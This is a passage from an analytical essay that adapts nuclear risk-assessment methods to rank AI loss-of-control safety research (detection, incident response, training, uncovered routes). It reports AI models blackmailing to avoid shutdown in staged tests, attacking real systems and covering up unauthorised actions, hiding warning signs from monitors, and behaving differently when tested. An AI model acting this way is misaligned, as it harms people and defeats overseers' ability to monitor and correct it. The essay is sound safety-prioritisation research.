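When the response is curved, an uncertain improvement can be much better or worse than a certain one with the same mean. For the AI agent with 1,000 tasks, an even chance of cutting the failure probability per task from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the risk by an expected 0.45. A certain cut to the midpoint, 0.00505, lowers it by only 0.006, because the risk stays close to 1. For the three identical checks, the certain cut is better. An even chance of cutting each check's miss rate from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the probability that all three miss a problem by an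 expected 0.059, while a certain cut to 0.35 lowers it by 0.082.

Correlation between the change and the slope matters even when the response is a straight line. The general formula is

expected fall in R = mean slope × mean change + covariance of slope and change

The covariance is positive if research tends to succeed when the slope is steep. In the AI example, the slope for d is proportional to m. Suppose the analyst thinks m is equally likely to be 0.38 or 0.02. The mean is still 0.20, but the slope for d is 0.144 in the dangerous case and 0.0076 in the safe one. Detection research succeeds half the time overall.

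| When detection research succeeds | Expected fall in R |
|---|---|
| Only in the dangerous case | 0.0217 |
| Half the time in each case | 0.0114 |
| Only in the safe case | 0.0011 |

Detection ranks first in the top two rows and last in the bottom one. An analyst who entered 0.20 for m and 50 per cent for the chance of success would get 0.0114 whichever row was true.

Either kind of correlation is plausible. Systems with dangerous aims might give researchers more misbehaviour to study, which would help detection research succeed where it is needed. But such systems might also be good at hiding their aims, in which case the new tools would work only on systems with little to find. Researchers can't tell which is true by testing harmless systems.

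It is better to ask forecasters how likely the research is to succeed if dangerous systems are common, because success in that case is worth 19 times as much as success in the safe case. The minimum chance of success in the dangerous case that detection research needs to beat incident response is between 39 and 44 per cent, whatever its chance in the safe case.

### Importance scores when the probabilities are uncertain

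The present values of m, d, r and s are also uncertain, and so is any ranking that depends on them. Engineers call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves epistemic, to distinguish it from the chance that a component with a known failure probability will fail. Howard Lambert suggested in 1975 that analysts could simulate how epistemic uncertainty affects importance rankings, but nobody published a systematic method for about twenty years, according to *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements* (Borgonovo, 2008).

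The method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every uncertain parameter, calculates all the importance scores, and repeats this thousands of times. Borgonovo arranges the results in a matrix, in which each entry is the share of draws where one event outranks another. An entry near 1 supports the ranking based on best estimates, and an entry near 0.5 means that the two events are about equally likely to rank higher.

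Borgonovo applied this to a loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho, with 4,096 draws and an error factor of 10 for each basic event. The top group of events by risk achievement worth stayed on top in every draw, but no event's rank by Fussell-Vesely importance was certain. The leading event by that second measure had a 46 per cent chance of ranking below one event close behind it and a 28 per cent chance of ranking below the event in tenth place.

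The stability of risk achievement worth is no reason to prefer it for choosing research, because much of that stability comes from the shape of the fault tree. Events joined by the same OR gate have the same risk achievement worth whatever their probabilities.

Borgonovo and Smith average over the uncertainty before calculating a single score. Their epistemic risk achievement worth is the mean risk if an event is certain, divided by the current mean risk. Suppose a system fails only if two identical parts both fail, and their shared failure probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. If one part is certain to fail, the mean risk is 0.2. The usual risk achievement worth divides this by the square of the mean probability, which gives 0.2 ÷ 0.04 = 5. The epistemic version divides it by the mean of the squared probability, which gives 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4.

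They tested the score on the NASA lunar model with 10,000 draws. When they drew every probability independently, the two versions agreed apart from rounding. When they accounted for parameters shared between events, 322 of the 342 events that could change places did so, by 13 places on average. In this model, then, uncertainty affected the ranking mainly because events shared parameters.

An analyst can average finite changes in the same way, by calculating the fall in R for each draw and taking the mean. This mean is the expected fall, and it accounts for any curves and correlations that the analyst built into the draws.

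### The chance that each direction ranks first

The same draws also show how often each research direction ranks first. A funder can learn more from these shares than from a single ranking, because a ranking looks the same whether the top direction ranks first in 95 per cent of the draws or in 40 per cent.

Suppose now that all four programmes can fail, independently of one another, and that each lowers R by its usual amount if it succeeds.

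| Research direction | Chance of success | Expected fall in R | Chance of ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40% | 0.0091 | 40% |
| Incident response | 90% | 0.0086 | 54% |
| Training methods | 90% | 0.0043 | 2% |
| Closing uncovered routes | 60% | 0.0038 | 4% |

Detection ranks first whenever it succeeds, because it produces the largest fall. Incident response ranks first when it succeeds and detection fails, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. (All four fail in 0.2 per cent of cases.) Incident response is therefore the most likely to rank first, even though detection has the higher expected fall. The chance of ranking first doesn't reflect the size of the lead, so it should supplement the expected fall rather than replace it.

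A comparison of projects must also use the same draws for each. Suppose detection and response are both certain to succeed, but m is either 0.38 or 0.02. The benefit of detection then ranges from 0.0023 to 0.0433, and that of response from 0.0010 to 0.0181. Because both benefits are proportional to m, detection's benefit is 2.4 times that of response in every draw, but the overlapping ranges alone don't show this.

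### Decisions that turn on a risk limit

Some decisions depend on whether R is below a fixed limit. NASA's astronaut office, for example, asks that the probability of losing the crew be below one in a thousand. If an AI developer could deploy a system only when R was at most 0.03, a funder might care more about whether research gets R down to that limit than about the expected fall in R.

Detection research with a 20 per cent chance of success would be expected to lower R by 0.0046, the least of the four programmes if the other three are certain to succeed. But it is the only programme that could meet the limit by itself, because success would lower R to 0.0252. Incident response would leave R at 0.0385, and the other two would leave it higher. The funder could lower R to 0.0285 without detection research, though, if there were enough money for all three of the certain programmes.

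Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, propose an importance measure for such decisions, based on the value of information. They call it decision worth. It is the expected gain from learning whether a basic event will happen before deciding to accept or reject a system. If L is the acceptable risk, R₁ is the risk with the event certain and R₀ is the risk with the event impossible, then

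decision worth = p × max(1 − R₁, 1 − L) + (1 − p) × max(1 − R₀, 1 − L) − max(1 − R, 1 − L)

The value of accepting the system is the probability that the top event doesn't happen, and the value of rejecting it is 1 − L. Each "max" is the larger of these two values. The first two terms describe a decision maker who knows about the event, and the last describes one who doesn't. The calculation needs no extra runs of the risk model, since R₁ is R times risk achievement worth and R₀ is R divided by risk reduction worth.

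In a coherent system, the formula reduces to two cases. If R is above the limit, decision worth is (1 − p)(L − R₀), or zero if R₀ is also above the limit. If R is within the limit, decision worth is p(R₁ − L), or zero if R₁ is also within the limit.

| Basic event | L = 0.03 (reject) | L = 0.048 (indifferent) | L = 0.06 (accept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| r | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
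| d | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| s | 0 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

With a limit of 0.03, uncovered routes score zero because closing all of them would leave R at 0.040, so the decision would still be to reject. Every score peaks at p(1 − p)B, where the limit equals the present risk. This peak value is the covariance importance that Hellmich used to reverse a slope ranking.

Borgonovo and Cillo study the same accident at the Advanced Test Reactor, in a version with 48 basic events. When they set the limit somewhat below the reactor's risk, only the failure of a particular pump had any decision worth. Reversing the decision would have required making that pump perfectly reliable, which they thought was probably unachievable. When they set the limit at a tenth of the risk, no single event had any decision worth. At least ten would have had to improve together, including valve failures and failures of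 all three deep-well pumps, so a manager would have had to overhaul the whole water system.

The zero scores are the most useful to a research funder because, when R is above the limit, a zero means that even a perfect result in that direction would not be enough by itself. The non-zero scores are harder to use. They measure the benefit of knowing whether a safeguard will fail, but research usually makes failure less likely without helping anyone predict when it will happen. Borgonovo and Cillo themselves recommend risk reduction worth for finding the component with the most room for improvement in an existing facility.

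### Paying to find out first

Value of information can also help a funder decide whether to run a pilot study. Suppose the choice is between detection research, which has a 30 per cent chance of success and would lower risk by 0.0228 if it succeeded, and incident response research, which is certain to work and would lower risk by 0.0095. Without a pilot, the funder should choose incident response. If a pilot could reveal whether detection research will succeed, the funder would switch in 30 per cent of cases and gain 0.0228 − 0.0095 = 0.0133 each time. The pilot is therefore worth 0.0040 in expected risk reduction.

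The value of a pilot that is never wrong is highest, at 0.0055, when the chance of success is 42 per cent, the break-even figure. It falls to zero as success becomes certain or impossible. A real pilot would sometimes give the wrong result, so these figures are upper limits.

Information has value only if it could change the decision. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, illustrate this with an owner who can keep a structure or upgrade it. Failure costs a hundred times as much as the upgrade, so upgrading pays if the failure probability is above 0.01. The present estimate is 0.0074, so the owner keeps the structure. Learning about an input helps only if it raises the estimate above 0.01.

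By this standard, learning m would be useless to a funder choosing between detection and incident response. It would move R from 0.048 to either 0.091 or 0.005, but both benefits would change by the same factor, so the choice would stay the same as long as the chances of success didn't depend on m. Many sensitivity measures score an input by how much it contributes to the uncertainty in the result. *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy* (Chen and Li, 2024) presents one designed for highly skewed distributions. Such measures can help an analyst who wants a more precise estimate of R, but they could lead this funder to seek information that wouldn't change the choice.

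The probability that information will change the decision is a simpler score, but it ignores how much the change is worth. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) compares three protection systems of different strength and cost. Learning the typical load and learning the strength of the cheapest system are about equally likely to change the choice (37 and 36 per cent), but learning the load is worth €336,000 and learning the strength is worth €459,000.

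### Expected reduction or robustness

Ranking by expected fall gives a small chance of a large fall the same rank as a certain smaller fall with the same mean. Many people would choose the certain one. Whether that is the right choice depends on why they prefer it.

The argument for using the expected fall in R is strong when the only concern is whether a catastrophe happens. Borgonovo and Cillo point out that anyone who prefers success to failure should pick the option with the highest probability of success. A certain fall in R of 0.01 and an even chance of a fall of 0.02 or no fall both prevent a catastrophe with probability 0.01. People are cautious with money because losing their savings would hurt them more than doubling their savings would help, but a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't has no equivalent of a partial loss.

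The expected fall in R also includes the value of research as a backup. Incident response research lowers R by 0.0095 if detection research fails and by only 0.0038 if it succeeds, so incident response research scores higher when detection research is less likely to succeed.

People who favour robustness reply that the probabilities are guesses. Regulators have faced the same difficulty with nuclear plants. Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, describes three ways to compare a plant's risk with an acceptance limit: use a single best estimate, use the mean, or require a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 per cent, that the risk is below the limit. Requiring such confidence makes sense if a small excess over the limit would do serious harm, or if the people supplying the estimates tend to be optimistic.

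Another reason for caution is that falling short can be worse than overshooting. Straub and colleagues describe a loss function for designs where too little capacity is worse than too much. At one setting, it penalizes a shortfall of one unit about twice as much as an excess of one unit, and at a stricter setting nearly four times as much. A funder who had promised to bring R below some level might reasonably use such a function and prefer the dependable programme.

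But robustness can mean more than one rule. Suppose forecasters can put the chance of success only between 20 and 60 per cent for detection research and between 85 and 95 per cent for incident response research.

| Programme | Expected fall, lowest chance | Expected fall, highest chance | Most the funder could miss by choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.0046 | 0.0137 | 0.0045 |
| Incident response | 0.0081 | 0.0090 | 0.0056 |

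A funder who wants the best worst case would choose incident response, because 0.0081 is more than 0.0046. A funder who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would choose detection. Both rules use only the ends of the ranges, so widening a range by a few points can change the choice even if the middle stays the same. These rules are easiest to defend when nobody can say which part of the range is more likely.

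When forecasters can give a central estimate, it shows how much expected risk reduction is lost by choosing the safer programme. At 40 per cent for detection and 90 per cent for incident response, choosing incident response gives up only 0.0006, which is a small loss if the 40 per cent is shaky. If the central estimate for detection were 60 per cent, the same choice would give up 0.0051, well over half of the risk reduction expected from incident response research.

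## Whether the size of the change can be estimated

Ranking by expected change requires a size for each change. The sizes in the AI example are invented, but an analyst advising a real funder would have to estimate them. George and O'Connell (1985) tried to do this in *Importance and Sensitivity of Parameters Affecting the Zion Seismic Risk* for the NRC, which wanted help allocating money for earthquake research.

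### Earthquake research at Zion

The Zion nuclear plant in Illinois already had a detailed earthquake risk model. According to that model, one reactor had a 3.8 in a million chance per year of releasing radioactive material because of an earthquake. The expected harm was 5.8 man-rem a year (a man-rem is a unit of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed). The model's inputs were well below the level of basic events. They included pipe strength and soil damping (how well the soil absorbs shaking), each with a typical value and a spread.

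George and O'Connell ranked possible improvements by multiplying two rates:

fall in risk per unit of effort = fall in risk per unit of improvement × improvement per unit of effort

The first rate is a slope, which their software calculated with the chain rule. The second was not in the plant's risk model. Working out how much each dollar would achieve was outside the scope of the project, so they estimated how much each input would change if people put the same "heroic" effort into each one over a fixed time, such as a year. Only the proportions between these changes have to be right for the ranking to be right.

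They moved nearly every typical value by a quarter of the standard deviation that expresses its uncertainty, and the soil's typical values by an eighth. An input that engineers knew little about therefore got a large assumed improvement. This rule is convenient, but uncertainty about a quantity is poor evidence that anyone can improve it.

| Input to improve (typical value) | Fall in risk, man-rem a year | Rank | Fall in release probability, per ten million a year | Rank |
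|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil damping | 0.61 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Vibration frequency of one emergency cooling pipe system | 0.60 | 2 | 1.3 | 13 |
| Strength of piping | 0.58 | 3 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Vibration frequency of the backup feedwater pipes | 0.51 | 4 | 1.7 | 11 |
| Soil stiffness | 0.28 | 5 | none (it rises) | – |
| Strength of the pump-house roof | 0.24 | 7 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Resistance of the reactor building's base to uplift | 0.19 | 10 | 5.3 | 2 |

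Most of the missing places belong to changes in spread. For example, making the base's resistance to uplift less variable ranks first by release probability but only twelfth by risk.

The two orders differ because most releases would be mild. About two thirds of the release probability came from the mildest category of release, which accounted for only 1 per cent of the expected radiation dose. An improvement that mainly prevents mild releases therefore ranks well by release probability but poorly by expected dose. Stiffer soil would even lower the expected dose while making a release more likely. Someone modelling AI also has to choose which measure to rank by, since the research that best prevents catastrophes of any size might not be the research that saves the most lives.

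The high ranking of piping strength surprised the authors, because earlier studies had found only a few pipe systems important. It ranks high partly because they applied one strength curve to all the piping, so improving that curve improves every pipe at once. The pump-house roof matters because they assumed its collapse would disable all six pumps beneath it.

The study is fairly good at separating a leading group of four from the rest, but poor at ranking the options within that group. Better estimates of effort could change the order of the top four, which are so close that an error of a fifth in one estimate could rearrange them. Soil damping would fall to fourth place if the same effort achieved half as much as assumed. The roof would need more than twice its assumed improvement to join the group.

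George and O'Connell called their effort estimates rough and wanted planners to refine them before any final allocation. They also named subject areas rather than projects, so it is unclear what an improvement in soil damping would involve. Research might show that the soil absorbs more shaking than engineers had thought, which would lower the estimated risk without making the plant safer.

The list is also not a forecast of what a whole programme would achieve. The ten largest falls add up to 3.7 man-rem a year, nearly two thirds of the total risk, but adding them ignores interactions. The authors' more careful theory of allocation recommends moving money towards the input with the largest fall in risk per dollar until diminishing returns make the fall per dollar equal for all inputs. They ranked the inputs instead because the full method requires knowing how returns diminish, and nobody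 had those figures.

### Slopes and shares in the same plant

The Zion study is also one of the few checks on how closely two standard rankings agree in a large risk model. For each of six earthquake levels, George and O'Connell ranked component failures by Fussell-Vesely importance and by Birnbaum importance, then correlated the two orders. A correlation of 1 would mean identical orders, and 0 would mean no relation.

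| Earthquake level | Events ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 13 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 43 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 66 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 86 | 0.50 |
| 6 (strongest) | 86 | 0.46 |

The authors took the mostly positive figures to mean that the rankings "generally agree", which seems to overstate the agreement. A correlation of about 0.5 leaves room for large disagreements, and at the highest level the event with the greatest Fussell-Vesely importance ranked 85th out of 86 by slope, with a slightly negative calculated slope. That may be because the accidents an earthquake can start exclude one another in this risk model, so making one more likely makes others, possibly worse ones, less likely.

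The correlations cover only events that had already passed a screen based mainly on Fussell-Vesely importance, so they do not apply to the thousands of combinations the analysts had discarded. The software also only approximated the slopes. But the correlations do show that the two measures would often have given a funder different rankings of the plant's leading components, even before accounting for what research could achieve.

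### What risk models of AI misuse provide

Nuclear engineers had decades of component tests behind their slopes. The closest counterparts for AI are risk models of misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm. The most developed method comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, who work for the organisation SaferAI and have tested it in depth on cyberattacks. They calculate the yearly harm from one type of attack as

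number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They break the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then installing malicious code. For each quantity, they first estimate a baseline without AI from incident reports and past cases. They then ask experts how the value would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. They repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty, which links scores on an AI test to the risk.

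The experts follow the IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and states how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. They discuss their answers as a group and revise them in private. Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers, usually a beta distribution, which can take many shapes and stays between 0 and 1. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation in which each set of values comes from a single expert, so one expert's pessimism about the whole attack carries through to the result instead of averaging out at each step.

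Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the subject in question. The companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), used nine human experts for one scenario and language models playing the part of experts for the rest. One human expert checked the language models' values for implausible ones.

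Some evidence suggests that the estimates are more than noise. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. Their simulated experts' answers also differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the researchers described the same AI systems using two different tests. However, the first check involved only one person and baseline figures for ordinary cyberattacks, and the answers in the second could be consistent but wrong. The simulated experts also closely matched only one of two human groups, so the human estimates are uncertain too.

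A larger difficulty for a research funder is that these experts estimated how much AI would raise the probability of each step, and the funder needs to know how much a proposed safeguard would lower it. Murray and colleagues suggest using the risk models to find bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back most, and directing defences accordingly. But when an attack requires every step to succeed, halving the probability of any one step halves the risk, whether or not that step is a bottleneck. New defences should therefore reduce risk most at the step whose probability they can cut by the largest proportion, and identifying that step requires another round of estimates.

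The same procedure could produce these estimates. Experts who can estimate how an AI system with certain skills would affect a step could presumably also estimate how a certain monitoring tool would affect it. In the AI example, experts might be asked what share of warning signs the monitors would miss in three years, with and without a particular project. Both figures are needed because d might change even if nobody funds the project.

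### Dependence and missing routes

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using a Bayesian network, with phishing as their case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, where each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that influence it. In the AI example, the table for the response would have one entry for cases the monitors miss and another for cases they catch, so nobody would have to assume that the two safeguards fail independently.

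Every such entry needs an estimate, and each added yes-or-no influence on an event doubles the number of entries, so an event with ten needs 1,024. In their later workshop paper on open problems, Jackson and colleagues also point out that a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers who change tactics in response to the defences.

Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but a simple one. They estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, which accounts for some of the dependence. They leave out other links, such as the likelihood of more people attempting an attack once it becomes easier. They also set to zero the term that normally represents routes the diagram omits. Doing that in the AI example would remove research on those routes from the ranking.

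Independence is especially doubtful for AI because a system's abilities tend to improve together. Jackson and colleagues note that a system good at writing malicious code is probably also good at evading detection. Similarly, a system that can hide warning signs from monitors might also be good at resisting a shutdown, and this kind of dependence raises the slope for d.

### From misuse to loss of control

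The AI example concerns loss of control, where the danger comes from the system's own aims. Analysts have much less to work with here than they do for misuse, because a misuse model can start from attacks that people carried out before they had AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no such baseline. They still expect their method to apply, because analysts can break a loss of control into steps and measure the harm. That is a reasonable basis for drawing the diagram, but it doesn't provide the probabilities.

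Cybersecurity also has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, which gives analysts a shared list of steps. Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for loss of control. They describe most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative and therefore hard to use for prioritizing safeguards.

Checking the results is harder still. Analysts can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes these risk models describe haven't happened. The 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper found no way round this, but they suggested partial checks, such as controlled trials of single steps. For misuse, researchers can give novices an AI system and measure how much it helps them. There is no obvious equivalent for m, because it would require deploying many dangerous systems.

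Near misses may fill part of the gap. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that AI systems including Claude have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now investigates the causes of such incidents. These cases could help analysts judge how often monitors miss warning signs, although they include only the incidents that somebody noticed.

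Expert estimates have their own biases. Touzet and colleagues warn that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure and too little to more common ones. Replacing the experts with language models is cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI systems are. The problem is worse for loss of control than for misuse, because the analyst is then partly trying to estimate whether the system is dishonest.

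### How much alignment training achieves

Measured results exist for one of the four research directions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways of training Anthropic's Claude models not to misbehave when they act on their own. Each test puts the model in a fictional situation where it has a goal and could reach it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22 per cent of the time across three such tests. The effect of further training depended heavily on the examples used.

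| Training examples | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Claude refuses the unethical option in similar situations | 15% |
| The same, but Claude also explains its values | 3% |
| A larger set of those explanations | about 1% |
| Claude advises people who face ethical dilemmas | about zero |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite of Claude's answers | 19% |

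These projects would look much alike in a grant application, but the reductions ranged from a seventh of the original rate to nearly all of it. Leaving out one editing step ruined the best project. The researchers were surprised that thousands of examples of good behaviour, in situations very similar to the tests, lowered the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. A forecaster who had seen only the plans would have had little chance of predicting these figures.

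Training on situations like those in the tests lowered the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Training on the advice examples did better on such an audit, although those examples had less in common with the original tests. Seven months later, Lindsey reported that alignment training still often generalizes poorly. A funder therefore can't assume that success on one test means an equal improvement elsewhere.

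The effect also depends on the system's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different intended values for each, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. An improvement measured on one model may therefore be larger or smaller on the next, even if the developer repeats the training exactly.

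### Why a test score is not a probability of failure

If a project cuts the rate of misbehaviour on a test from 22 to 3 per cent, it would be a mistake to lower m by the same nineteen points, from 0.20 to 0.01. The test rate is the share of staged situations in which one system misbehaves, while m in the example is the probability that a developer deploys a system with dangerous aims. A system with such aims could misbehave in only 3 per cent of staged situations, and a system without them could misbehave in 22 per cent because it treats the scene as fiction.

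Kutasov and colleagues found signs of the second problem. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name, and they think the model was partly continuing a dramatic story instead of acting as itself. The experts at the workshop worried about the opposite error, in which a system recognises a test and behaves differently, so a low score could hide dangerous aims.

An analyst can at least state how much of the improvement on the test they assume carries over to m. Going from 22 to 3 per cent is a proportional cut of 86 per cent. The next table applies different shares of that cut to m and compares training methods with the other three directions, whose assumed changes are the same as before.

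| Share of the cut that carries over | New value of m | Fall in R | Rank of training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.183 | 0.0041 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.157 | 0.0104 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.114 | 0.0207 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.027 | 0.0415 | 1 |

Training methods rank above detection if more than about 55 per cent of the cut carries over, and last if less than about 15 per cent does. The published test results don't settle where in this range the true share lies. But this share is easier to argue about than m, and experiments provide some evidence about it. The failure on separate audits is evidence for a low share when developers train on situations like those in the test, and the better audit result for the advice examples is evidence for a higher one.

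Training on the test can also raise other probabilities in the fault tree. Kutasov and colleagues warn that it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Suppose such a project lowers m from 0.20 to 0.18 but also raises d by spoiling a test that the monitoring team relies on. The benefit disappears once d reaches 0.57. An analyst who follows the rule that each research direction changes only its own probability would miss this effect.

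The baseline for detection is also changing. Developers often monitor a system by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If d would rise to 0.70 without new research, a project that kept it at 0.50 would lower R by 0.0152 compared with doing nothing, which is more than the benefit assumed for incident response.

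### Leaving the guesses out or writing them down

One response to such thin data is to rank by slope without forecasting the changes. The argument is that the slopes come from the risk model, and multiplying them by guesses only adds error. George and O'Connell's study gives this some support, because its slopes rested on years of engineering work while its estimates of effort mostly followed one rule of thumb.

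For loss of control, though, the slopes are guesses as well. The slope for d is mr(1 − s), so it is uncertain whenever m is. If experts can only put m between 0.05 and 0.40, the slope for d lies between 0.019 and 0.152. To match training research, detection research would then have to take between 1.6 and 12.6 points off d for every point that training research takes off m. A funder who refuses to forecast the changes avoids one source of error but still faces this one. The funder must also assume that every direction moves its probability by the same amount, which the results for alignment training make hard to believe even within a single direction.

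Alternatively, one can write the guesses down and check how wrong they can be before the decision changes. In the AI example, detection research is estimated to lower R 2.4 times as much as incident response, 3.6 times as much as closing uncovered routes and 4.8 times as much as training methods. Each estimate might be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. In the worst case, the estimate for detection is too high and the estimate for the other option is too low, so the ratio between them is overstated by a factor of 2.25. That is less than 2.4, so detection still comes first. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2, the ratio could be overstated by a factor of 4, and detection would be certain to rank above only training methods.

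So the estimates don't need to be precise, but they need to be better than order-of-magnitude guesses when the leading directions are this close. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that two risk models might give very different figures for the expected damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order, which is all a funder needs. Such agreement is reassuring when different people have built the models on different assumptions, but much less so when they have all consulted the same few experts.

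Readers may forget how weak these estimates are once they are written as numbers. A ranking that gives the fall in R to four decimal places looks like a measurement. The IDEA procedure helps by requiring each expert to give a range, which an analyst can carry into the ranking. A funder can also ask people with no stake in a project to estimate its effect, because researchers applying for money have a reason to be optimistic about their own work.

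Recorded guesses can be checked later. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials of how much AI helps attackers and then compare them with the results. Funders of safeguard research could do the same for d and r. Before and after a project, testers can plant misbehaviour for the monitors to find, and a response team can rehearse a shutdown, although planted misbehaviour may be easier to spot than real misbehaviour. No comparable exercise exists for m, or for the routes in s that nobody has thought of, so a forecaster's good record on monitors would be only weak evidence about their forecasts for training methods and uncovered routes.
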